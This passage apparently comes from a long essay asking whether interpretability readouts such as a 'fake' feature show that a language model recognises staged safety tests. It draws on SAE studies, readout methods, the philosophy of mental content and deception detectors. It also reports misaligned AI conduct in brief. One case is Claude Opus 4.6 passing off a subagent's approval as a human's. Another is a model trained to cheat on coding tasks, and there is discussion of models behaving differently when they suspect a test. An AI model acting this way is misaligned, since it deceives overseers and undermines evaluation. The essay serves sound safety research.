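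The researchers then made some features much rarer than others, as they are in real text. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. A feature for "this scenario is staged" is probably rare in the ordinary text that SAEs learn from, so an SAE could miss it. The SAE would then have to represent the pattern using more common features with other labels.

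Nobody knows the true features of real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three kinds that had random parts, mostly using activations from the open model Gemma-2-2B. In the first kind, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values. In the second, the encoder weights stayed at theirs. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the feature directions could move only a limited distance from where they started.

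| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction of activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

All three baselines still learn something, so these results don't mean that SAE labels are arbitrary. If only the directions are random, the encoder can still learn when each feature should be active, which is what the label describes. A soft-frozen direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value, which leaves up to 36% of its squared length free to point elsewhere. That is a lot of freedom in a 2,304-dimensional space, where a random starting direction has hardly any meaning of its own. Korznikov and colleagues do establish that good scores on these measures don't prove an SAE has found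 the model's own features.

### Features that respond to a cue

A label can also fit nearly every passage in a test set and still misdescribe the feature. Text that contains step-by-step reasoning also contains a lot of "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature for those words would look like a reasoning feature. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) explains why sparse autoencoders might be especially prone to this.

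An SAE's sparsity penalty can favour a simple cue over the varied behaviour that comes with it. Suppose a reasoning passage produces an activation with two parts. One is a cue of strength 1 along a single direction. The other also has length 1, but because there are many ways to reason, it is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, with 0.1 on each. If the SAE has a perfect dictionary, with one feature per direction, and the sparsity penalty λ is 0.4, the best solution subtracts 0.2 from every strength and sets anything smaller than 0.2 to zero. The cue is kept at 0.8, and the other part, which was half of the activation's squared length, is lost. Real training is messier than this example.

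Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. In each, they took the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning and other text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into text with no reasoning in it. This significantly raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. A language model also wrote counterexamples for the features they analysed further. Some were passages without reasoning that activated the feature, such as a chatty complaint about a noisy coffee machine, and others were paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate it. No feature passed all the tests, and steering with the top candidates barely changed performance on reasoning problems.

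The test was strict, because each feature was tried with several ways of inserting tokens and classified by the strongest effect. A feature that responds to "wait" might also have a real role in reasoning, since a model that has just written "wait" is often about to reconsider, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that cue and reasoning are often coupled. Reasoning may also be too broad for any single feature to track. "Staged" and "buggy" are narrower, so features for them may do better, but they should face the same two tests. For the "fake" feature, this means checking whether it activates when somebody adds a melodramatic phrase to a genuine email, and whether it stays active when somebody rewrites the staged emails in a duller style.

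Steering is often the last check on a feature's label. If strengthening the "bridge" feature makes the model talk about bridges, the label is presumably right. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce such results from Anthropic with publicly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They found interpretable features and could steer with them, but steering was fragile, and its effect depended on the layer, the strength and the context. They also had trouble distinguishing thematically similar features. The coffee feature in the title suggests that a feature can depend partly on spelling, since coffee and coffins have little else in common.

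Steering can also push a feature far beyond its normal strength. In one example, Claude 3 Sonnet was asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store and answered "Walk". With its "transit infrastructure" feature set to five times the highest activity observed, it answered "Walk across the bridge". This is good evidence that steering this feature can make Claude mention bridges, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at normal strengths.

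Defenders of SAEs can fairly reply that Llama 3.1 8B is a small model and that better SAEs might steer it more reliably. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume its features resemble those of Anthropic's models. They also point out that Anthropic's own researchers have described automatic labels as only hypotheses about what a feature represents. There would be little to dispute if everyone used the labels that way, but problems arise when people restate "the feature we labelled 'fake' was active" as "the model thought it was fake".

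### Whose features are they?

An SAE learns to rebuild activations from features, and nothing in its training requires the model to use those same features. Some of the structure in activations comes from the text, where words and topics occur in clumps. Even a random network passes some of this structure along, which is one explanation Heap and colleagues offer for their result. An SAE may therefore find real features of the activations that the model never uses in its computation.

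How much this matters depends on which version of the feature hypothesis one accepts. The weak version is that models represent many concepts as directions, and there is good evidence for it. The strong version is that the model's whole computation consists of such directions, each with a meaning that a person could state without knowing about the rest of the network. If the strong version were true, a large enough dictionary of features would list everything the model can have in mind, and an auditor could in principle search it for "staged".

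A larger dictionary of features can describe a model less accurately than a smaller one. Suppose a model represents whether a scenario is staged separately from whether it consists of emails, code or chat. Five features would describe this, two for staged and real and three for the formats. A big enough dictionary could instead contain six, one for each combination, such as "staged emails" and "real code", and rebuild the activations just as well. Those six features would not show that the model represents staging and format separately.

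Some intermediate results may also have no meaning outside the computation, like a counter in a program's loop. A system can also behave as if it believed something without storing that belief anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a chess program that "thinks" it should get its queen out early, although nothing in its code states this. A model could likewise treat staged emails differently because of many small learned tendencies, without having a "staged" direction.

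SAEs can be useful without the strong version, and most people who work on them don't need it. A particular direction only has to be one the model uses, which researchers can test by intervening on it. The objection therefore does little to weaken the case for a well-tested "fake" feature, but it is a much bigger problem for the inference that a model hasn't recognised a test because no feature with a suitable label was active.

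### Several meanings of "fake"

Even when the model uses a direction, its label can be too vague for us to tell what is going on. The cases below all come from Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

| Where "fake" appeared | What would be fake | Who would be faking it |
|---|---|---|
| Emails in the blackmail scenario | The situation | The testers |
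| Planted search results | The results | The apparent attacker |
| A failed search for a bug | The bug Claude is about to insert | Claude |
| A message passing off a subagent's approval as a human's | The approval | Claude |
| An ordinary coding request to a model trained to cheat | Unclear | Perhaps the model |

In the fourth case, Claude Opus 4.6 had one of its subagents (a copy doing part of the task) approve an action, then used the approval as if a person had given it. "Fake" and "fraud" appeared as it composed the message. For a safety tester, this is nearly the opposite of the first two cases, because Claude would be deceiving somebody rather than being suspicious of somebody else.

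In the last case, the words may partly reflect what the model had read about cheating, as well as any disposition to cheat. The researchers who made that model first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then let it practise on such tasks. Gurnee and colleagues found that "fake", "secretly" and similar words were already prominent after training on the documents alone, and that practice strengthened them.

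Interventions don't remove this ambiguity. If removing the "fake" direction makes a model more likely to commit blackmail, that direction may have marked the scenario as staged or the model's own plan as dishonest. To tell which, researchers need to look at what else changes, such as whether the model's output still states that it is being tested.

The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, describes a related conflation of role-play and deception inside the model. A detector built on such a representation could flag an actor playing a liar as well as an actual liar, even though the actor isn't lying to the audience. "Deception" would then be too narrow a label for a pattern that also covers open pretending.

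Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 system prompts that told it to play one of 40 characters, including a cynic, a demon and a poet. "Disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly at the token that marks the start of the Assistant's turn, but not when the prompt identified the model as Claude. Neither the researchers nor the model was deceiving anyone in these role-plays. Staged tests also ask the model to play a part, so "fictional" in the blackmail scenario could mean that Claude has recognized a deception, or that it is playing an email assistant in what it treats as a story.

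### Several meanings of "error"

Anthropic reports that the J-lens showed "ERROR" as Claude read buggy code. The word most naturally suggests that Claude had noticed the bug, but it could also be a prediction of an error message. Buggy code is often followed by one, for example on programming forums, and the J-lens also picks up words that a model may produce later.

Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens gave phrases for one piece of buggy code that fit both readings. "Delete keys while iterating" describes the bug, while "TypeError: dictionary changed" looks like a forecast of an error message, though Python would report a RuntimeError. When the researchers let the model continue from the same place, it wrote the next bit of code, "return d". The phrases therefore weren't the model's next words, but they could still be a forecast of later text. A bug that gives a wrong answer without any error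 message would be a better test. If "ERROR" still appeared over that bug, but not over a correct version of the code, it would look much more likely that the pattern represents the bug itself.

The word could also concern the model's own performance. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied out an unrelated sentence. The concept usually appeared in the readout anyway, along with words beginning with "fail" in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%. In the base model, which lacked the later training that turns it into the Assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither kind of word appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. Claude could have noticed its own failure, but Gurnee and colleagues point out that the words could instead be a response to the instruction. Comparing trials in which the suppression worked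 with trials in which it didn't would help distinguish these explanations, but with these prompts it almost never worked.

### Chance hits and false alarms

A long transcript gives an irrelevant word many opportunities to appear. Gurnee and colleagues report readouts from 25 layers, so a passage of 300 tokens has 7,500 cells, one for each combination of token and layer. If an irrelevant word reaches the top of the readout in 1 of every 1,000 cells, it will appear there about 7.5 times by chance. Gurnee and colleagues used a list of 28 test-related words for the blackmail scenario. If each appeared at that rate, an auditor looking for any of them could expect about 210 chance hits. Neighbouring cells also tend to have similar readouts, so chance hits would come in clusters, which look more convincing than isolated hits.

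The rate of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration, and the true rate depends on the word, the text and how far down the list the auditor looks. In some of the experiments it was evidently very low. When Claude copied a sentence without being told to think of anything, the target concept almost never reached first place. Chance also doesn't explain the deception words in the model trained to cheat, since a comparison model given the same 40 prompts had essentially none. The risk of being misled by chance is greatest when somebody scrolls through a transcript and finds a single striking word.

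The remedy is to choose the words and layers before looking at the data. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does something like this. It tests whether groups of J-lens words, including Gurnee and colleagues' test-related list, can predict how a specially trained model behaves. The researchers averaged each group's score over a range of layers they chose independently of that behaviour.

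When staged conversations are rare, the word "fake" can mislead even if the direction tracks staging quite well. Suppose that the direction is active in 90% of staged conversations and 5% of real ones, and that 1% of all conversations are staged. Out of 10,000 conversations, it would be active in 90 of the 100 staged ones and 495 of the 9,900 real ones. Only about 15% of the conversations in which it was active would be staged. In a laboratory where half the conversations are staged, that figure would be about 95%, so laboratory results would greatly overstate how reliably the direction indicates staging in ordinary use.

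Some of the 495 false alarms might not be mistakes by the model. A real conversation can contain a phishing email or a forged invoice, and "fake" would then correctly describe the email or invoice, though not the conversation as a whole.

Gurnee and colleagues built a score from two words, "fictional" and "simulation", by subtracting the average for a hundred unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar". They compared it with an NLA-based check on about 94,000 positions where Claude Opus 4.6 was about to respond during automated audits. The check had flagged 198 of these (0.2%) as silent recognition of a test. In a sample of all the flagged positions and 594 others, the score was higher at a flagged position than at an unflagged one about 85% of the time.

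Even so, the score would produce many false alarms. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off low enough to catch half of the 198 positions would also catch about 7% of the rest, or roughly 6,500. Fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would agree with the NLA check. Gurnee and colleagues present the score only as a proof of concept and suggest having a language model filter the results, since "fictional" could come up in a real discussion of novels. The NLA check may also be wrong. All these conversations were staged, and the check is meant to detect whether Claude had recognised that at a given moment, which nobody can verify directly.

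### Missing and invented content

The J-lens has some limits that no choice of threshold can fix. It outputs only single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot". A reader who doesn't already suspect blackmail may think "black" refers to the colour. A more abstract idea may spread over so many tokens that none stands out. A list of words also can't distinguish "the emails are fake" from "the emails are not fake", or from a question about whether they are.

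In the experiments where Claude copied out a sentence, mentioning a concept in the prompt put it in the readout almost as often as instructing Claude to concentrate on it. An email containing the words "this is not a fake" might therefore put "fake" in the readout whether or not Claude judges the email to be fake.

Some readouts make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues think these are a minority in the middle layers, but haven't measured how common they are. They don't know whether the cause is noise, concepts without a one-word name, or content that people fail to recognise. Reporting only the readouts that make sense makes the method look more reliable than it is.

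NLAs can express whole statements, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that many of those statements are false. Gurnee and colleagues expect fewer false statements from their oracle lens, because they train its equivalent of the rebuilder first and then freeze it, so it can't adapt to details the describer invents. The lens's reconstructions are considerably worse, however. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, an article about NLAs, adds that the descriptions depend on the layer examined, and recommends independent validation even for recurring themes.

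When two methods disagree, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. In one conversation, a user wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian. According to the NLA, Claude had represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". An automated auditor using the J-lens found nothing specifically Russian there and rejected the claim. The benchmark took its correct answers from the NLA study, so this counted against the J-lens. But the NLA's description of the early Russian content may have been false, or the J-lens may have missed that content, and we can't tell which from the two readouts alone.

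## What separates a signal, a representation and a thought?

Suppose a researcher finds a direction that is reliably strong on staged scenarios and weak on genuine emails, but is also strong on novels. The direction might represent "staged", in which case the model misclassifies the novels, or it might represent "fiction", in which case the model classifies both correctly. Only the first interpretation would suggest that the model can recognise a test.

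Philosophers have argued about this kind of question for decades, mostly in the case of animals. A theory of content tries to explain why an inner state is about one thing rather than another, and it must allow that the state can be wrong.

### Why carrying information is not enough

The simplest theory holds that a state is about whatever it carries information about. Information here is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses the standard measure, in which R is the inner state, z is the condition in the world and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits:

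`I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)`

Suppose a set of 100 texts contains 25 staged scenarios, 25 passages from novels and 50 genuine emails, and a direction in a model's activations is active on all the scenarios and novels but none of the emails. The uncertainty about whether a text is staged is 0.81 bits before anyone checks the direction. If the direction is inactive, the text is certainly not staged, so no uncertainty remains. If it is active, the chances are even, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so the direction carries 0.31 bits of information about whether a text is staged. It also carries 0.31 bits about whether the text is from a novel, and 1 bit about whether somebody made the text up.

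These numbers rank the three conditions, but they give no reason to call the direction's activity on a novel a mistake. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but a tree with misleading rings hasn't made a mistake about its age. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares concepts of representation across several fields, gives the example of a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to the left for an object on the right. This person is making an error even though the state of their visual system depends on the scene as closely as anyone else's does, so the amount of information can't explain the error.

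Appealing to causes instead doesn't help, because if a state represents whatever causes it, it can never be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) attributes this objection to the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose Joan sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If her state represents whatever causes it, then it represents cats or small foxes, and she was right. By the same reasoning, the direction would mean "staged or a novel", and activating on either could never be a mistake.

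Fodor's own solution was the asymmetric dependency theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates to 1987. On this theory, foxes set off Joan's "cat" state only because cats do. If cats stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but if foxes stopped, cats would still set it off. In principle, one could test a model for this kind of dependence by retraining it until staged scenarios no longer activate the direction, then checking whether novels still do. They probably would, because pretraining data contains far more fiction than staged tests. If they did, the direction's basic meaning would be "fiction".

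### What the state is for

The philosopher Fred Dretske explained error in terms of functions. In his terms, a state indicates a condition only if the condition is certain to hold whenever the state occurs, given normal background conditions. By this standard, the direction in the example indicates that a text is made up but not that it is staged. A state can't indicate something false, so Dretske defined a representation as a state with the function of indicating something. The metal strip in a thermostat has the function of indicating the temperature, and it keeps that function when it is bent and reads two degrees too high.

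An engineer gives the strip its function. In an animal, a function can come from evolution or from learning, when conditioning puts an existing indicator in control of some behaviour because of what it indicates. Training might do the same in a language model. In pretraining, a direction that separates fiction from fact would help predict the next word, since novels and news reports continue differently. Its function would then be to indicate fiction, and the model would be right about the novel. But later training often uses invented scenarios. If this training gave the direction control over the model's behaviour in tests because it was active in them, its function could become to indicate a test. A novel pasted into a chat would then activate it wrongly. To find out which happened, researchers would have to track the direction's influence on later layers throughout training.

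Dretske's theory has trouble with alarms, which can be useful without being reliable. A rabbit does well to run from many shadows that aren't hawks, because a needless run does it little harm, while a hawk could kill it. In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

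In Ruth Millikan's theory, a state's content depends on how it is used. *Teleosemantics* (2016) explains this with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey calls and others respond, and the call's content is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. In a language model, the earlier layers produce a pattern and the later layers use it, so the content of a direction depends on what the later layers do when it is active, and when that would be the right thing to do. If they make the model discuss people as characters, the direction means something like "fiction", which is different from "this is a test". If they make it stop expressing concern for victims, the direction may mean "nobody will get hurt", which also differs from "this is a test" because it is true of novels and plenty of ordinary conversations as well as most tests.

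Theories like this often fail to single out one meaning. A frog that snaps at flies could be representing a fly, a small dark moving thing, or food. In a pond these nearly always go together, so the frog's history and behaviour fit all of them. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga calls this indeterminacy one of the most prominent objections to naturalistic theories of content, argues that existing accounts can't solve it, and proposes another. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* reports a conversation with three philosophers who considered the whole project a failure, though the writer thought it had made important progress.

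The pessimists may be right that no theory will give every state one exact meaning, but an auditor only has to distinguish the meanings that would change the verdict on a test. Language models are also convenient to study because a researcher can write thousands of texts that separate fiction, testing and harmlessness, such as a test made entirely of real documents, and see which of the three the direction tracks.

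### Harding's criteria

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who complains that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". A gun's firing pin responds reliably to the trigger and makes the gun fire, but nobody explains the shot by saying that the pin represents the trigger. Ramsey worries that, in the same way, calling a mere detector a representation adds nothing to the explanation if all we know is that it reacts to something and that something else follows.

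*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) requires the system's operations to be sensitive to what a state is about, not just to its position in a space of statistical associations. This is reasonable but hard to apply to a network, where every operation works on positions in a space.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three testable criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property of the input. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able, in principle, to misrepresent the property. Harding links these criteria to the philosopher Nicholas Shea's theory, in which a state's content is the information that helps explain how a system performs a task it has learned or evolved to do.

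Activations pass the test for information if a probe can use them to predict the property on new inputs. To test for use, researchers intervene to remove that information. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode it, so Harding requires the intervention to make every plausible and successful probe less certain. For example, if a probe gave "staged" a 90% probability, its uncertainty was 0.47 bits, and lowering the probability to 50% would raise the uncertainty to 1 bit. Probes for other properties should hardly change. If the model then does worse at its task, it was using the information.

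Harding explains misrepresentation with a hypothetical model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. The researcher can shift the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, without changing anything else. If the model's judgment improves, the original activation misrepresented the word.

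The same procedure would work for the novel. The researcher asks the model to summarise a chapter and shifts the activation until the probes classify the chapter as "not staged". The summary might improve, perhaps because the model stops adding remarks about tests. In that case, the direction misrepresented the chapter as staged. If the summary gets worse because the model now reports the plot as news, "fiction" is the better label. If the summary doesn't change, the model wasn't using the direction for this task.

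The researcher still has to choose how to measure the quality of a summary, and Harding leaves open which probes count as plausible. It is also hard to change one property without affecting others. For example, "staged" and "fictional" occur together so often that shifting one will usually disturb the other.

Yetman's conditions for representation are similar to Harding's, but Harding's apply to one task at a time, while Yetman requires a representation to support behaviour across the whole range of situations in which the property matters. A map of Toronto, for example, should help its owner get from any point in the city to any other. This requirement seems right for "fake" as well, since a direction that affected the model only in one blackmail scenario would be more like a trigger than a representation of staging.

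Yetman also drops the requirement that misrepresentation be possible. A driver who keeps to the highways can do perfectly well with a map that has the highways right and everything else wrong, which shows that an inaccurate representation needn't lead to failure. But the example depends on the rest of the map being wrong, and a theory of content should explain what makes it wrong. A tester who wants to know whether a model was mistaken about some emails needs this requirement, which is Harding's third criterion.

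The clearest success so far involves something much simpler than "fake". Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on transcripts of Othello games that listed moves but gave no rules and didn't show the board. Yetman reports that when they retrained it on data with a quarter of the possible games missing, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time, so it can't have relied on memorised games alone. Probes could read the state of the board from the network's activations. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that when researchers changed an activation from "black tile on e4" to "white tile on e4", the network's moves suited the altered board. The activation now misrepresented the actual game, which anyone could check against the transcript. There is no equally clear rule for when a scenario counts as staged.

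### From a concept to an attitude

"Black tile on e4" can be true or false, unlike "fake" on its own. Chalmers uses this distinction to separate two goals of interpretability. One is to find the concepts a system uses. The other, which he calls propositional interpretability, is to find its propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to rain. These have the two things a thought needs, a complete content (the proposition) and an attitude towards it.

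Chalmers gives an example of why knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to identify a thought. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents a war starting can have that as its goal or merely believe that it has happened.

A model could take different attitudes toward the proposition "these emails are fake". If it believes the proposition, it will discount the emails. If it only supposes it, to work out what would follow, it may go on treating them as real, and if it fears it, it may look for confirmation. With the proposition "I send a fake email", the attitude could also be an intention. Attitudes also come in degrees, so a model that assigns a 20% probability to the emails being fake should behave quite differently from one that is nearly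 sure.

Some attitudes are active at a particular moment, and others are standing. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, for example. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network active attitudes would be in the activations and standing ones in the weights. A model may well have a standing belief that AI companies test their models with invented emails. But calling "fake" a thought requires an active judgment that these particular emails are invented, and having the standing belief doesn't imply that the model is making that judgment. The absence of "fake" from a readout also doesn't show that the model lacks the standing belief.

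Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of all the important attitudes in a system. He gives a small example of a log for a chess program, which includes the goal of winning and a judgment, with a credence of 0.8, that a certain move will win. A similar log for the blackmail scenario might include the goal of passing the test and a judgment, with a credence of 0.8, that the emails are staged.

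Existing methods give only parts of such a log. SAEs could list active features, but Chalmers points out that a feature needn't correspond to a concept the model is using. Claude 3 Sonnet's "sycophancy" feature is active when the model flatters somebody, but one can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy. Similarly, an "error" feature might be active when a model writes careless code, even if the model has no thought about errors. But some features may correspond to whole propositions. One candidate is a feature whose label is that some code is unsafe.

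Feng and colleagues went further in 2024 by probing for how concepts combine. They trained one probe to find names and another to find countries. A third probe checked whether a name and a country belonged together, using the fact that the vectors of a matching pair share values in a particular part of the activation space. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". A similar method might show whether "fake" belongs with "emails" or with the model's own plan. Chalmers finds this work suggestive but highly regimented, since researchers have to decide in advance which kinds of proposition to look for.

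In 1982 the philosopher Gareth Evans proposed a further requirement, the generality constraint. Someone who can think that a is F must also be able to think that b is F, for any other thing b they can think about, and that a is G, for any other property G they understand. A model that can think "these emails are fake" should also be able to combine "fake" with an invoice or a passport, and "these emails" with "genuine" or "urgent". A pattern that occurs only when the model reads melodramatic office emails, and has no parts that can be recombined, would fail this requirement even if it perfectly distinguished staged emails from real ones.

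A fact-editing experiment shows what a partial failure might look like. Meng and colleagues altered one layer of a model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But as Chalmers notes, the prompt "Rome has a tower called" didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower". The edit changed more than a single phrase, but it didn't give the model a belief about the tower that it could use whether a prompt started from the tower or from Rome.

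Chalmers offers generalised propositional attitudes, which needn't be mental states, for people who doubt that models have minds. In this sense even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70. If "thought" means only this, it is much easier to show that a feature that reads as "fake" is a thought, but the claim is also much less exciting than Anthropic's language suggests.

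### What a belief would require

Belief is the attitude that matters most for a tester. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) suggest looking for an internal mark that tags a sentence as true or false and is used by the model in producing its output. They propose four standards for such a mark, and a model can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. Where the model ought to know the answer, the mark should mostly be right. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for truth that scored over 80% on a set of common facts. Their data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but no negated ones like "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original data, and nobody could have known this from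 the original scores alone.

The second standard is coherence. The mark should be the same for two sentences that mean the same thing and opposite for a sentence and its negation. A method that measures belief in "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work when "and" joins them. This is close to Evans's constraint, though it concerns whole sentences rather than their parts. Coherence isn't sufficient on its own either, because a mark that tracks what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as one that tracks truth.

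The third standard, uniformity, requires a model to represent truth the same way for every subject. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction for truth differed even between affirmative and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein treat this as weak evidence against uniformity, and they regard the standard as partly practical. A model could track truth differently for each topic, but researchers would then have great difficulty reading its beliefs.

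Finally, the model must use the mark as one uses a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising somebody who wants to stay dry and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers flip the mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should start recommending the newspaper. That change makes sense given the altered belief, whereas a garbled answer would only show that the intervention had damaged something.

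A strong "fake" direction doesn't meet these standards by itself, because they apply to a mark on the sentence "these emails are staged". The mark should be opposite for "these emails are genuine" and the same for "nobody really sent these emails". It should also work for staged code and search results. Removing the "fake" direction may only stop the model from considering whether the emails are fake, while flipping the mark would make it take them to be genuine. Either change could make the model behave worse in a test.

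Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a model's beliefs must also be stable over time, but suggest that it may be reasonable to expect some stability within a conversation. If a model has judged an email thread to be staged, that judgment shouldn't vanish three emails later unless something in those emails counts against it. So a "fake" feature that activates only briefly, at one dramatic sentence, would be weak evidence of belief.

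### Theories that don't look inside

According to some theories, no inner feature could settle what a model believes. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes two of them. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. In Robert Stalnaker's version, someone who believes that P is inclined to do whatever would get them what they want if P and their other beliefs were true. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a system has the beliefs that make the best sense of its behaviour. Dennett calls a system "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent.

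On these views, a model believes that the emails are fake if it behaves accordingly in enough different circumstances, whether or not it has a "fake" direction. A strong "fake" direction that never affected anything the model did would not count as a belief. The readout is at most a clue to how the model will behave.

These views are difficult to apply to a single scenario, because beliefs and desires explain behaviour together. A model will refrain from blackmail if it believes the emails are staged and wants to look safe, but also if it believes they are real and wants to do the right thing. An interpretationist would examine many more cases, especially those in which looking safe and doing right require different actions. On this view, if no possible behaviour could distinguish the two descriptions, there would be no further fact about which was correct. People who regard belief as an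 inner state would disagree, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote an estimate that theirs is probably the majority view among contemporary philosophers of mind.

Eric Schwitzgebel holds a third view, that belief also involves dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his view, a model that behaved and reasoned as if the emails were staged but had no conscious experiences would be a borderline case of a believer.

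Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus mainly on language agents, programs that combine a language model with files for memories and plans. They argue that the best candidates for an agent's beliefs are sentences in its memory file. If an agent wrote "this is probably a test" in its notes and later planned around it, that sentence would be a better candidate for a belief than any activation. Most disputes about "fake" features concern cases where the model has written no such sentence.

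Behaviour is also a more limited guide to models than to people. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can learn what a person believes by offering bets, but a model can't collect its winnings and may not care about money. However, researchers have almost perfect access to a model's internal states. That is a good reason to use internal features as evidence, even for someone who thinks belief is ultimately a matter of behaviour.

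### Sceptical arguments

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the common objection that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. They argue that this confuses what training rewards with how the model achieves it. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, and humans came to track the truth about many things because it helped them do that.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) makes a more careful argument. Suppose Sita sees something in the window, thinks it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people would still call her statement false, so what "bat" means here must depend on her intention. The paper argues that expressions in general need such intentions to have a meaning, and that language models don't have them. If so,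 the token "fake" means nothing when a model produces it, and a disposition to produce it is not a sign of a thought about fakes.

One well-known reply is that a model may borrow the meanings of its words from the people who wrote its training text, as a person can talk about Aristotle without having met him. Another is that a word's meaning may consist in its relations to other concepts, which a model could learn from text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject both. But their premise that models lack the right intentions is close to the point in dispute about "fake", so it needs evidence about what happens inside models. If a model's activations distinguished the two kinds of bat and its later layers relied on the difference, it would have a state that played at least part of the role of Sita's intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also accept that people can gain knowledge from a model's outputs.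 So even if they are right, an auditor could learn something from "fake" in the way one learns from a thermometer.

Other sceptics have a methodological worry. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that testing a deception detector requires examples in which the model is known to be deceiving someone, which requires knowing what it believes and intends. They compare a stick insect, a dog and a poker player. The insect's camouflage misleads birds without the insect doing anything. The dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. The poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think.

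Like the dog, a model that behaves well in melodramatic scenarios may have learned to be careful around affairs and threats without having any view about whether anyone is testing it. Smith and colleagues add that a prompt can change what a model believes, so a statement that looks like a lie may be honest in its context. They think beliefs and goals are hard to attribute to current models at best, and that there may sometimes be no determinate answer.

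They also describe a way to make progress. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned a habit. Similarly, researchers can give a model good evidence that the emails are genuine while leaving the drama as it is. A "fake" signal that disappears when the model gets this evidence looks more like a belief than one that persists. The test doesn't fully solve the problem, because researchers still have to assume that the model took in the evidence and found it convincing.

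*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have been inventing a name for it, or she may have signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Summerfield and colleagues blame the failure of that research on hype, biased researchers, reliance on anecdotes, and the lack of a clear theory of what would count as language. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

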